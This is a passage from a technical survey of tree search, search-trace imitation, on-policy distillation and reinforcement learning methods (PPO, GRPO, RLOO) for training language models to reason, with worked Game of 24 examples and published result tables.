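Long chains of thought may not divide neatly into sentences or steps. *DeepSearch* (2025), a method for searching during reinforcement learning, cuts the text every 256 tokens, even mid-sentence, so a solution of 16,384 tokens has at most 64 levels in the search tree. *DeepSearch* also tests chunks of 128, 512 and 1,024 tokens. Longer chunks left fewer places to branch and made the search less likely to find a correct solution.

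At the other extreme, a node can be a whole solution. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems such as LLaMA-Berry in which each branch is a rewrite of a finished answer. This keeps the tree small, but the feedback gives little information about where an answer went wrong.

### Learned values, rollouts and the bill

The evaluation stage must score unfinished solutions, which a trained value network can do in a single pass. Feng and colleagues trained one on the policy's own sampled solutions and compared it with the method in *Tree of Thoughts*, which prompts an ordinary language model to rate each position. With Llama 2 7B as the small policy in both cases, search solved 64.8% of Game of 24 puzzles using the trained network and 21.0% using ratings from GPT-3.5, a much stronger model. On GSM8K, it solved 52.5% of problems with the trained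 network and 45.8% with GPT-3.5's ratings.

Rollouts need no training, and the estimate is accurate with enough of them. Xiang and colleagues used 128 per partial solution, which reduces the typical error for a value near 0.5 to about 0.04. They tried this on one hard problem that Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model they used, had solved in 8 of 128 attempts. A single tree took up to 20 million tokens, about $100, and up to half an hour. At that price, building a tree for each of the 747,000 problems in one training set described below would cost about $75 million.

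The result was also poor training material because the search kept backtracking and repeating itself, even from positions with a value of 1.0, where every rollout had succeeded. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the exploration bonus, though they didn't test other settings because of the cost. A best-first search on the same problem backtracked less, and mostly around a few key steps.

Typical budgets in mathematics are far smaller. Wei and colleagues list 16 to 128 rollouts per problem, trees 8 to 20 steps deep, and c between 1 and 4. They recommend tree search mainly where a program can reliably check the final answer, because a search favors whatever its scorer overrates.

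Tree search also has to beat plain sampling with the same compute. Many early comparisons matched only the number of finished solutions, although tree search generates many extra tokens for each one. Feng and colleagues roughly matched the number of tokens, using a baseline that sampled many solutions and chose among them with an outcome reward model.

| Task | One answer, no search (%) | Many samples plus reward model (%) | Tree search (%) | Tokens: samples / tree |
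|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.4 | 52.3 | 51.9 | 500 / 561 |
| Game of 24 | 12.7 | 50.6 | 63.3 | 684 / 412 |
| PrOntoQA (logic puzzles) | 48.8 | 83.2 | 99.4 | 273 / 190 |
| Chess endgames (win rate) | 58.1 | 73.8 | 96.9 | 782 / 797 |

Tree search did no better than sampling on GSM8K, but it helped on the other tasks, where an early mistake is more likely to invalidate the steps that follow.

### TS-LLM: one round of search and training

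*Toward large reasoning models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of expert iteration in which the search also supplies step labels for the reward model. Feng and colleagues ran one round of this cycle with their system, TS-LLM. They searched for solutions to the GSM8K training problems, added the correct ones to the original training data, and fine-tuned the policy on the result. They retrained the value network and the outcome reward model on all the solutions, both correct and incorrect.

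Training raised the policy's accuracy without search from 41.4% to 47.9%. The old policy had scored 51.9% with search, so training gave the policy about 60% of the benefit of search. Search with the new models scored 56.5%. Retraining only the value network and reward model gave 53.2%, and retraining only the policy gave 54.1%, so both updates contributed.

In a control experiment on GSM8K, sampling 100 solutions per problem without a tree and training on the correct ones reached 47.5%, only 0.4 points less than the first result, which used a tree. The tree helped more on a chat task scored by a preference reward model, where training on search results raised the average reward from 0.39 to 1.87 and training on the best plain samples raised it only to 1.16. PPO, the standard RLHF algorithm, reached 2.53 without a tree, but it made many updates while TS-LLM made one.

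### ReST-MCTS: labels that measure progress

A finished search tree contains step labels at no extra cost, because it records which steps led to correct answers. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, turn these records into a score for how far a partial solution has got. Let m_k be the number of steps still needed after step k, along the shortest correct route in the tree. The score starts at v₀ = 0, and then

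v_k = max(0, v_{k−1} ± (1 − v_{k−1}) / (m_k + 1))

The sign is plus if the tree contains a correct answer beyond step k, and minus otherwise. For a wrong step, m_k keeps its previous value.

In the puzzle, the solution 7−5=2, 2+2=4, 6×4=24 scores ⅓, ⅔ and 1. If the second step is 2−2=0, which leaves 0 and 6 and cannot make 24, the score falls from ⅓ to ⅓ − ²⁄₉ ≈ 0.11. The score measures progress rather than expected reward, since a good first step scores only ⅓ even when the policy is certain to solve the puzzle from there. It also inherits a weakness of *Math-Shepherd*'s hard labels, because one lucky success anywhere after a faulty step is enough to label that step as good.

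The researchers trained a process reward model on these scores and a policy on the correct solutions, then searched again with both. After two rounds, they compared the resulting policies with those from ReST-EM, a simpler method that samples whole solutions and trains on the correct ones. For all three starting models, the policies trained on search results scored 2.2 to 2.6 points higher on average across three benchmarks.

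Results on MATH alone were mixed. Llama 3 8B rose from 20.8% to 34.3%, barely ahead of the simpler method's 33.5%. A version of Mistral 7B rose from 29.3% to 31.1% in the first round, then dropped to 24.4% in the second. The third model, SciGLM, ended slightly below where it began. Llama's average over the three benchmarks was 29.0, no better than the untrained model's average when its prompt included a few worked examples.

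The reward model's improvement was clearer. After the first round, the search did not consistently beat a majority vote on MATH that used the same number of tokens. With the reward model from the later round, the search reached 48.5%, compared with 42.5% for the vote.

### rStar-Math: four rounds with a small model

In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft ran the cycle on a much larger scale, using 747,000 mathematics problems with known answers. Their policy writes each step both in words and as Python code. The program runs the code and discards any step whose code fails. This catches some errors immediately, but code that runs can still be wrong.

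Their selection rule is UCT, an older relative of PUCT that leaves out the policy's prior:

Q(s) + c√(ln N_parent / N(s))

where N(s) is the number of visits to the step and N_parent the number to the position before it. Each finished solution earns +1 if its answer is correct and −1 if not, and the back-up stage adds that number to every step on the path. A step that has led to six correct solutions and two wrong ones has a total of 4 over eight visits, so Q = 0.5.

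This is close to a rollout label, with the same noise, and the researchers did not trust the exact numbers. The extremes are more reliable than the ranking among several correct steps, so at each point in the tree they took the two steps with the highest Q that had led to a correct answer and the two with the lowest Q that had led to a wrong one. They then trained a reward model, which they call a process preference model, to score the first two above the others, using the Bradley–Terry loss from RLHF. In a search with the final policy, it reached 89.4% on MATH, compared with 88.2% for a network trained to predict Q directly. An outcome reward model choosing among complete samples reached 82.6%.

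The 7-billion-parameter model was too weak to produce good data at first, so the 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder-V2 ran the searches in the first round, which took about two weeks on 80 H100 processors. The small model ran the searches in later rounds, which took about three days each on 60 older A100 processors, except for the last, which took a week. In the last round, problems still unsolved after 16 rollouts got 64 more and sometimes 128. The share of problems with at least one correct solution rose from 60% in the first round to 90% in the fourth, and from 21% to 81% for olympiad problems. The researchers checked 20 of the problems that remained unsolved and found that the dataset had the wrong answer for 19 of them.

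Each round started from the original base model and fine-tuned it on the two best solutions to each problem. Without search, the policy's accuracy on MATH rose from 58.8% to 69.6%, 73.6%, 75.8% and finally 78.4%. The large model used to start the process scored 75.3% on MATH, but it still scored higher than the final policy on two of the seven benchmarks. On AIME 2024, the policy's accuracy rose from 0% to 26.7%.

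With search, the final models scored 89.4% on MATH and 50.0% on AIME, so much of the benefit of search never reached the policy. A further experiment suggests why. When the researchers kept the first-round policy and replaced only the reward model with later versions, search accuracy on MATH rose from 75.2% to 87.0%, most of the way to the full system's score. Over the four rounds, the system improved most at recognising good steps, which training the policy on finished solutions does not directly teach.

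Guan and colleagues also tested whether tree search produced better training data than plain sampling. Fine-tuning the base model on the fourth round of tree-search solutions gave 78.4% on MATH, while fine-tuning it on the best of 32 plain samples, chosen by an outcome reward model, gave 73.4%. This is better evidence for tree search than TS-LLM's 0.4-point difference, but the comparison did not control for computation, and tree search had made far more than 32 attempts at hard problems.

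TS-LLM, ReST-MCTS and rStar-Math all train the policy on the best complete solutions and do not use the visit counts, which record how the search divided its effort. In Hex, Anthony and colleagues had found that a network learned more from these counts than from the move the search chose. None of the three papers tests whether the same holds for language.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

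DeepSeek tried a similar cycle early in its work on R1 and abandoned it for two reasons, described in *DeepSeek-R1*. First, text has exponentially more possible continuations than chess, so the developers limited how far the search could extend each node, which could leave it stuck with the best of a poor set of options. Second, the value model guides every step of the search, and DeepSeek found it so hard to train a good one that the cycle of search and training did not keep improving the policy. *DeepSeek-R1* still reports that tree search can improve answers when it has a pre-trained value model.

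The report includes no measurements and, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) points out, does not specify whether DeepSeek made this attempt before or after training R1-Zero.

The results from smaller models partly support DeepSeek. In the Game of 24, results depended heavily on whether the search sampled 6, 20 or 50 continuations, as one would expect if limiting the search cuts off good routes. rStar-Math partly counters DeepSeek's point about the value model, since four rounds of training kept improving both its models once the researchers trained on comparisons instead of exact values. But it worked only on problems with known answers, and its training solutions were at most 4,096 tokens long. R1-Zero wrote up to 65,536 tokens, which makes the search tree much deeper. R1-Zero also scored 77.9% on AIME 2024 without any search program, against rStar-Math's best of 53.3%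 with one. R1-Zero was a far larger model, so this doesn't settle which method is better, but it explains why DeepSeek had little reason to continue with search.

### When more search makes the answers worse

Another possible reply is that the selection rule was at fault. PUCT was designed for games, and Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* that it can waste a large search budget on language problems. They repeated the TS-LLM set-up with Llama 2 7B, using progressively wider and deeper trees and more simulations, and accuracy rose at first and then fell.

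In trees that ended in wrong answers, the search had spent most of its visits on a few steps and neglected the alternatives. This happens because the formula's bonus for a neglected step grows only with the square root of the total visits. If the value network overrates both a step and the positions beyond it, extra visits confirm the mistake. The program then chooses the overrated step because it has the most visits.

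ReSCALE replaces PUCT at the root with sequential halving, a method for finding the best of several options on a fixed budget. With eight candidate steps and 24 simulations, each candidate first gets one simulation. The best four then get two more each, and the best two of those get four more each. The winner becomes the next step. This tests every candidate while giving more simulations to those that are harder to tell apart. ReSCALE chooses the initial candidates by adding a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each step's probability under the policy and taking the steps with the highest totals. This is equivalent to sampling from the policy without drawing the same step twice.

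| Task | Tokens per problem | PUCT (%) | ReSCALE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 500–2,000 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| GSM8K | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| GSM8K | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6 | 58.4 |
| Game of 24 | 200–2,000 | 74.4 | 71.6 |
| Game of 24 | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| Game of 24 | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9 | 85.3 |

At the largest budget on GSM8K, PUCT did no better than best-of-32, which scored 53.4% with about a fifth of the tokens. The decline on the Game of 24 is small, about as large as the variation between settings within one budget. In a separate test on GSM8K, restoring PUCT at the root lowered ReSCALE's score by 4.7 points and removing the random numbers lowered it by 1.7, so most of the improvement came from the halving.

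ReSCALE changes neither the policy nor the value network, so its results show that a search can fail because of how it allocates its computation, even when its models are good enough to do better. DeepSeek's failure is therefore weaker evidence that tree search cannot work for language. But Ugadiarov and colleagues tested short problems with a small model and did not train on the search's output. ReSCALE also does not address DeepSeek's main complaint, because sequential halving still relies on the value network to choose which half of the candidates to drop.

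## Training the model to imitate the search

A language model can learn to imitate the solution that a search finds or the record of the whole search, including failed attempts. Training on solutions teaches the model to answer well in one pass, while training on records teaches it to write out a search of its own. TS-LLM, ReST-MCTS and rStar-Math all train the model on solutions.

### Copying the solution

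The simplest way to copy solutions needs no search tree. The Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts from questions with known answers but no worked solutions. As Xiang and colleagues describe it, the model writes a chain of thought and an answer to each question, a program discards every attempt with a wrong answer, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the rest. The improved model then tries the questions again. Fine-tuning minimises

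−E[log π(S, a | q)]

where q is the question, S the steps, a the answer, and the average E runs over the attempts that passed the filter.

STaR's training is close to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With that reward, the simplest reinforcement learning rule also updates the model only on successes, making each one more likely. But STaR trains repeatedly on one batch of old attempts, while reinforcement learning keeps sampling new ones as the model changes.

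Lucky guesses pass this check, as they do any answer check, and a question that the model never answers correctly adds nothing to the data. A search program helps because it solves some of the questions that the model can't solve alone.

### Turning a tree into one text

Xiang and colleagues extend STaR to whole searches. The developer keeps the search trace Z along with the solution S, and trains the model π to produce both from the question q by minimising −E[log π(Z, S | q)]. A program checks only the final solution, so the trace can contain any number of mistakes.

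Stream of Search, a 2024 method by Kanishk Gandhi and others, writes a line of text for each thing the search program does: generating a new position, moving to it, going back to an earlier one, or checking a result. Moon, Park and Song (2024), in *Guided Stream of Search*, print examples from Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target changes from puzzle to puzzle. A simplified trace for 2, 5, 6 and 7 might read:

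```
Start: 2, 5, 6, 7. Target: 24.
Try 6×7=42. This gives A: 2, 5, 42.
Go to A: 2, 5, 42.
Try 42+5=47. This gives A1: 2, 47.
Go to A1: 2, 47.
Try 47÷2=23.5. Not 24.
Try 47−2=45. Not 24.
Back to A: 2, 5, 42.
Try 42÷2=21. This gives A2: 5, 21.
Go to A2: 5, 21.
Try 21+5=26. Not 24.
Try 21−5=16. Not 24.
Back to start: 2, 5, 6, 7.
Try 7−5=2. This gives B: 2, 2, 6.
Go to B: 2, 2, 6.
Try 2+2=4. This gives B1: 4, 6.
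Go to B1: 4, 6.
Try 4×6=24. Target reached.
```

The solution has three calculations and the trace has ten. The model can't delete the lines about 42, so whenever the trace returns to an earlier position, it names that position and repeats its numbers. In training, the model predicts the whole trace token by token, including the dead ends, with the same loss as for any other text.

An exhaustive search would often produce a trace too long for the model's context, which was 4,096 tokens in Moon and colleagues' experiments. Stream of Search therefore uses heuristics to keep its searches short, but this leaves more puzzles unsolved.

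The trace above also contains no reason for abandoning A after two tries. If the program used a simple rule based on the numbers, the model can learn it. But if the program gave up because 128 rollouts had all failed, or because it had access to the correct answer, nothing in the text explains the decision. Xiang and colleagues warn that this may make such traces hard to learn, and suggest adding written self-assessments.

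### Mazes and number puzzles

Searchformer, by Lehnert and colleagues (2024), learned from A*, a route-finding algorithm. A* always extends the position with the lowest sum of the cost so far and the estimated cost remaining. Each training text listed the positions, costs and estimates in order, followed by the finished route. The researchers compared models trained on these texts with models trained on the routes alone.

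In the results that Xiang and colleagues reproduce, training on search traces worked much better than training on routes alone at every model size and amount of data tested. In small mazes, a model that wrote only the route did about as well as smaller models that wrote out the search, but it fell behind as the mazes grew. This fits the argument that a written solution leaves out work that hard problems require. The disadvantage of traces is their length. An A* trace can grow exponentially, while the route grows only in proportion to the number of moves. Lehnert and colleagues later fine-tuned their model to write shorter traces.

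Stream of Search applied the idea to Countdown, training a 250-million-parameter model on traces from two standard algorithms, depth-first and breadth-first search. When Xiang and colleagues varied how many tokens such a model could write, its success rate rose by a roughly constant amount each time the limit doubled. Schultz and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with traces of Monte Carlo tree search in board games. Their training texts included the search settings, so a user could later ask the model for a larger or smaller search.

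These experiments show that small models can learn to write out an effective search. They don't establish whether the same number of tokens would achieve more if used for independent attempts.

### Guiding the search with known solutions

A model trained to imitate clumsy searches learns to repeat their mistakes. STaR-style filtering, which keeps only the model's successful traces, helps a little, but Moon and colleagues also wanted to use the known solutions. They first tried giving their Stream of Search model the opening steps of a solution as a hint. It solved 73% of the training puzzles when given one correct step and 92% when given two. But the model would rarely have written these traces without the hints. Its average loss on them rose from 0.11 with one step to 0.23 with two, and fine-tuning on such unlikely text can damage what the model has already learned.

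They solved this by inserting the correct steps into the model's own failed searches. Suppose the model tries 6×7=42 as a first step, then tries 5+6=11 instead, and never reaches 24. The program picks one of these first steps at random, say 5+6=11, and replaces it with 7−5=2. It deletes everything after it and lets the model continue from 2, 2 and 6. If the model fails again, the program inserts the next correct step in the same way. The finished trace still contains the model's own dead ends, so the correct step comes after a natural-looking search.

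In *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training*, Moon, Park and Song tested a later version on Llama 3.2 1B. The table gives the percentage of Countdown puzzles that at least one of several sampled traces solved.

| Training | 1 sample | 4 samples | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream of Search | 55.3 | 69.6 | 73.3 | 77.1 |
| Plus filtered self-training | 62.3 | 71.3 | 73.6 | 76.6 |
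| Plus guided self-training | 62.7 | 84.6 | 90.8 | 96.8 |

Guided training was barely better than ordinary filtering with one sample per puzzle, but 20 points better with 32. Ordinary filtering made the model more consistent on puzzles it could already solve, but didn't increase the number it could solve in 32 tries. Guided training increased that number because it gave the model successful traces for puzzles on which its own attempts had failed.

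The advantage was smaller on a more realistic task, repairing faulty programs. With 32 samples on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, a Qwen2.5 7B model solved 25.8% before training, 30.4% after ordinary filtering and 33.9% after guided training. The method also needs a correct solution to every training problem. A program can generate these solutions for Countdown, but they are scarce for the problems where search would help most.

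Putting the known steps into the training text worked better than rewarding the model for finding them. In the earlier experiments, reinforcement learning brought the Stream of Search model to 65.1%, and a bonus for reaching each correct intermediate position raised this only to 66.0%. Reinforcement learning after guided training reached 74.8%.

### Teaching the model when to go back

A developer can also teach backtracking without full search traces. In *Step Back to Leap Forward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models on ordinary correct Countdown solutions and on partial correct solutions followed by one wrong step and a special marker meaning "go back". In the puzzle, a text of the second kind could be 7−5=2, then 2−2=0, then the marker.

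Write p for the correct beginning, e for the wrong step and b for the marker. The loss on one of these texts is

−log π(p | q) − log π(b | q, p, e)

There is no term for the probability of e, so the model learns to recognise the wrong step without learning to write it.

This training by itself barely improved single-pass accuracy. Llama 3.2 1B solved 28.9% of puzzles, compared with 28.6% after training on correct solutions alone. Accuracy rose much more when an outside program sampled several continuations, used the marker to reject bad ones, and picked the remaining one to which the model gave the highest probability. It reached 66.7% with eight samples and no going back, and 73.5% with 32 samples and one round of going back. So the model had mainly learned to judge its own steps, and the program still did the searching.

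Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions that this search found. One round raised its single-pass accuracy by about 40 points, to near the accuracy of the search, and after three rounds its single-pass accuracy was higher than the search's. The final model therefore no longer needed to backtrack, although the method was meant to teach backtracking. The experiments covered only Countdown, and the larger Llama 3.2 3B model did worse than the 1B model, reaching at most 64.1%.

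Other researchers do train the model to write the mistakes. Ye and colleagues (2024), as described by Xiang and colleagues, inserted wrong steps into solutions to synthetic school mathematics problems and followed each with a marker and the correct step. Inserting mistakes at a rate of 50% raised the accuracy of a small model (124 million parameters) on hard problems from 78% to 94%. Another group taught Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B to abandon unsafe answers and start again. The effect was weak after imitation and much stronger after reinforcement learning.

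*ASTRO* (2025), from Meta, uses ordinary language instead of an artificial format. It turns Monte Carlo tree searches into written reasoning in which the model reflects on a mistake and returns to an earlier point, trains a model on these texts, and then applies reinforcement learning. The motivation was that most open copies of reasoning models started from models that already backtracked before reinforcement learning, which left it unclear how to improve a model that did not.

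### Where imitation goes wrong

*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), a study using Countdown and Sudoku, identifies two problems with training on explicit backtracking traces. The model learns the search strategy it was shown, even if another would suit it better, and it writes too much. Reinforcement learning after imitation let models find more efficient strategies.

A more general problem is that imitation trains the model only to continue text written by its teacher (the search program or stronger model being copied), but in use the model continues its own text. If it makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, it has had no practice at continuing from there, so another mistake becomes more likely. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one the teacher would never write, the chance of at least one such token is 63% after 1,000 tokens and over 99% after 5,000. Search traces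 are especially vulnerable because they are long. They do contain mistakes and recoveries, but the mistakes are the search program's, and a language model may make different ones.

Xiang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on sequences of up to seven wrong solutions to a MATH problem followed by a correct one, and let it decide when to stop. The model learned to write more solutions for harder problems, averaging 2.45 on the easiest and 5.84 on the hardest, but its accuracy rose by only 2% in the best run.

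They blame the small size of the MATH training set and a mismatch between the model's earlier reinforcement learning and training on text it hadn't written. Ordinary fine-tuning made the same model worse. The result shows that a model can learn when to keep trying without getting much better at finding the answer, but it doesn't show that revision is useless. Similar experiments with a fixed number of revisions had gained 6 to 7%.

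### Scoring the student's own text

On-policy distillation addresses this mismatch by having the student write and the teacher grade. The student samples an answer to question x, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given to each token at that point. With π for the student and π_T for the teacher, training minimises

KL(π ‖ π_T) = E[Σₜ (log π(yₜ | x, y_<t) − log π_T(yₜ | x, y_<t))]

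where the average E is over answers that the student writes. This is called the reverse KL because ordinary imitation minimises KL(π_T ‖ π), an average over the teacher's answers. Ordinary imitation penalises the student for giving low probability to something the teacher writes. The reverse version penalises the student for writing something to which the teacher gives low probability, so it corrects the mistakes that the student actually makes.

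Suppose each step of the puzzle is one token, and the student's probabilities for the first step are 0.6 for 6×7=42, 0.2 for 7−5=2 and 0.2 for a third start. The teacher's are 0.14, 0.82 and 0.04, the probabilities from the tree search in the earlier example. If the student writes 6×7=42, its score is log(0.14/0.6) ≈ −1.46. If it writes 7−5=2, its score is log(0.82/0.2) ≈ +1.41. The student gets this feedback immediately, before anyone knows whether the answer will be correct.

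Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) gives a real example. A small model was asked how many whole ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan, and it treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding text.

### The teacher as a reward

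The log-ratio log(π_T/π) can replace the advantage in a reinforcement learning program. The teacher then scores every token, whereas an answer check gives one reward for an entire solution. Thinking Machines point out that the change can take a single line of code in programs that already have a KL penalty. The developer removes the reward r from the RLHF objective E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) and replaces the reference model with the teacher.

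Maximising the RLHF objective, like on-policy distillation, minimises a reverse KL divergence to a target policy. RLHF's target is the ideal policy π*, which reinforcement learning can only approach by trial and error, whereas the target in on-policy distillation is an existing model, from which the developer can obtain the probability of any token.

The savings can be large. Thinking Machines reproduced results from Alibaba's Qwen team, which started with a small model already trained by imitation.

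| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55.0 | Not reported |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 17,920 |
| Imitation, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 1,800 |

In their own experiment, on-policy distillation raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score on the same test from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. They estimate that further imitation would have needed 9 to 30 times as much computation to reach 70%. They also trained a model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the result into the model they had started from. The distillation took fewer than 10 steps.

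These comparisons exclude the computation used to train the teacher. Reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to find a strategy that works, while distillation transfers a strategy that has already been found. Thinking Machines calls the reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher assigns the text a high probability. This protection depends on the quality of the teacher, because the student will also learn the teacher's errors.

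On-policy distillation also has trouble teaching a step that the student never writes, because the teacher can grade only the student's own output. So developers usually start with ordinary imitation, which can introduce new steps, and then switch to on-policy distillation.

### Merging specialists in DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* uses on-policy distillation to combine many models into one. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, each with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It also trained separate versions for different amounts of reasoning. More than ten of these models then taught a single student, which minimised

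Σᵢ wᵢ KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

where πᵢ is a specialist and wᵢ its weight. The aim is for the student to follow the mathematics specialist on mathematics problems and the coding specialist on programming. This stage entirely replaced one in which the previous generation had trained on all kinds of tasks together with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reports that it largely avoids the loss of ability that often comes with mixed training or with averaging the weights of several models.

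At every position, DeepSeek computed the exact average of the log-ratio over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. It did not use the sampled token's log-ratio alone as the advantage, because those estimates were noisy and often made training unstable. In the puzzle, a single sample gives −1.46, +1.41 or −1.61, depending on which step the student writes, while the average over all three is −0.91. Storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary for every position and teacher would have taken too much memory, so the system stored each teacher's last internal state and recalculated the probabilities when needed.

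Like the visit counts in Hex, a full set of probabilities contains information about the alternatives that a single choice does not.

### A model as its own teacher

If no stronger model exists, the teacher can be the same model with extra information in its prompt. In the method that Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, propose, a model attempts a problem and receives feedback, such as an error message or a successful attempt at the same problem. It then rereads its original attempt with the feedback f in view. The advantage of token yₜ is

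log [π(yₜ | x, f, y_<t) / π(yₜ | x, y_<t)]

If the feedback makes a token look like a mistake, its probability falls and its advantage is negative. GRPO instead gives every token in an attempt the same advantage.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, this method raised Qwen3-8B's score to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the samples. The benefit grew with model size, as one would expect, because the teacher's only advantage is what it can work out from the feedback.

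*Self-Play Search Distillation* uses the record of a search as the extra information. Molfetta and colleagues took the records from networks that played four simple board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello, and ran 50 simulations of tree search for each recorded move. A program turned each record into a short text that compared the chosen move with at most one alternative and, where possible, included an opponent's reply. The program replayed every move to check the text. The teacher was a frozen copy of the language model with this text in its prompt, while the student had only the board and the rules. The student wrote its own reasoning and learned to match the teacher's probabilities at every token.

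To find out how much the search itself contributed, the researchers ran a control that used the same training method but took its moves and explanations from fixed rules instead of a search. They also tried ordinary imitation of the search texts. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | Imitating search texts | Self-distillation, rule-based player | Self-distillation, search |
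|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 30.3 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 48.3 | 46.8 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 74.9 | 75.4 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5 | 20.2 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

Qwen3-4B-Base gained 12.5 points, of which the rule-based player accounts for 9.8 and search for only 2.7. Some of those 9.8 points may come from simple behaviors that a base model lacks, such as reasoning before it answers and putting the answer in the expected format. The training method mattered more than the search, since self-distillation scored 6.3 points higher than imitation of the same search texts. For the other models, search added less than half a point over the rule-based player.

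Search made more difference in games the models had not trained on. Qwen3-4B-Base won 45% of these after learning from search and 35% after learning from the rule-based player. Imitation brought its win rate only to 20%, and its share of legal moves fell from 65% to 35%. Imitation hurt Qwen3-8B with thinking on even more, cutting its win rate from 54% to 16%, though its mathematics scores barely changed.

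Molfetta and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on games with altered rules for scoring, movement or winning. With the same number of training steps, its average mathematics score rose from 36.6 to 39.2, so a greater variety of games raised the score about as much as search had.

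## Reinforcement learning with step and outcome rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so unlike in imitation learning, it isn't limited to what a teacher has already written. Much of the difficulty is deciding which parts of a long attempt deserve credit.

### From a score to a change in the model

Suppose the policy π has written an answer y to question x, and each token yₜ has an advantage Aₜ. The simplest update changes the model's weights in the direction that most increases

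Σₜ Aₜ log π(yₜ | x, y_<t)

Tokens with positive advantages become more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Writing the answers takes a lot of computing time, so developers often make several small updates from one batch. After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm in RLHF, corrects for this with the ratio

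ρₜ = π(yₜ | x, y_<t) / π_old(yₜ | x, y_<t)

where π_old is the policy that wrote the batch. PPO maximises

E[Σₜ min(ρₜ Aₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ)]

The clip function moves any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε to the nearest end of that range. Suppose ε is 0.2, and the puzzle step 7−5=2, treated as one token, had a probability of 0.2 when it was sampled and has an advantage of +0.4. Once its probability reaches 0.24, the ratio is 1.2, and raising it further doesn't increase the objective for this batch, which limits how much one lucky sample can change the policy. The minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. If other updates have pushed the step's probability down to 0.1, the ratio is 0.5 and the unclipped term is the smaller of the two, so training can still push the probability back up.

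PPO gets its advantages from a critic, a network that estimates the value V(s) of the text so far. With δₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), the change in value at token t, the usual estimate is

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

where the value of a finished answer is its actual reward and λ is a number from 0 to 1. Suppose the critic gives the puzzle a value of 0.2 at the start and the policy solves it in three steps, for a reward of 1.

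| Step | Value after it | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7−5=2 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 2+2=4 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 6×4=24 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At λ = 0, the credit for every step but the last depends entirely on the critic. At λ = 1, the advantage is the actual reward minus the critic's estimate before the step, so a poor critic makes the updates noisier but doesn't bias them. According to *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), developers set λ to about 0.95 in RLHF and very close to 1 in training with answer checks, because they generally consider critics too inaccurate to rely on.

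Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. The policy writes G answers to the same question, and every token of answer i gets the advantage

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R₁ … R_G) / (standard deviation of R₁ … R_G)

where Rᵢ is the reward for the answer. Leaving aside how the developer averages over tokens, GRPO maximises

E[(1/G) Σᵢ Σₜ min(ρᵢₜ Âᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âᵢ)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

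The first part is PPO's clipped objective, averaged over the group. The second is the KL penalty from RLHF, which some developers of reasoning models leave out.

Suppose four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If the correct answer was a search trace that tried 6×7=42 before going back, the tokens of that dead end also get +1.73. Answers that start with 7−5=2 succeed more often, but this difference only emerges over many samples.

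Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight, so a single correct answer among eight gets +2.65. A variant called RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) skips the division and subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward. In the group of four, the correct answer gets +1 and the rest get −0.33. With either method, the model learns nothing from a group with identical rewards.

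### Placing a learned reward

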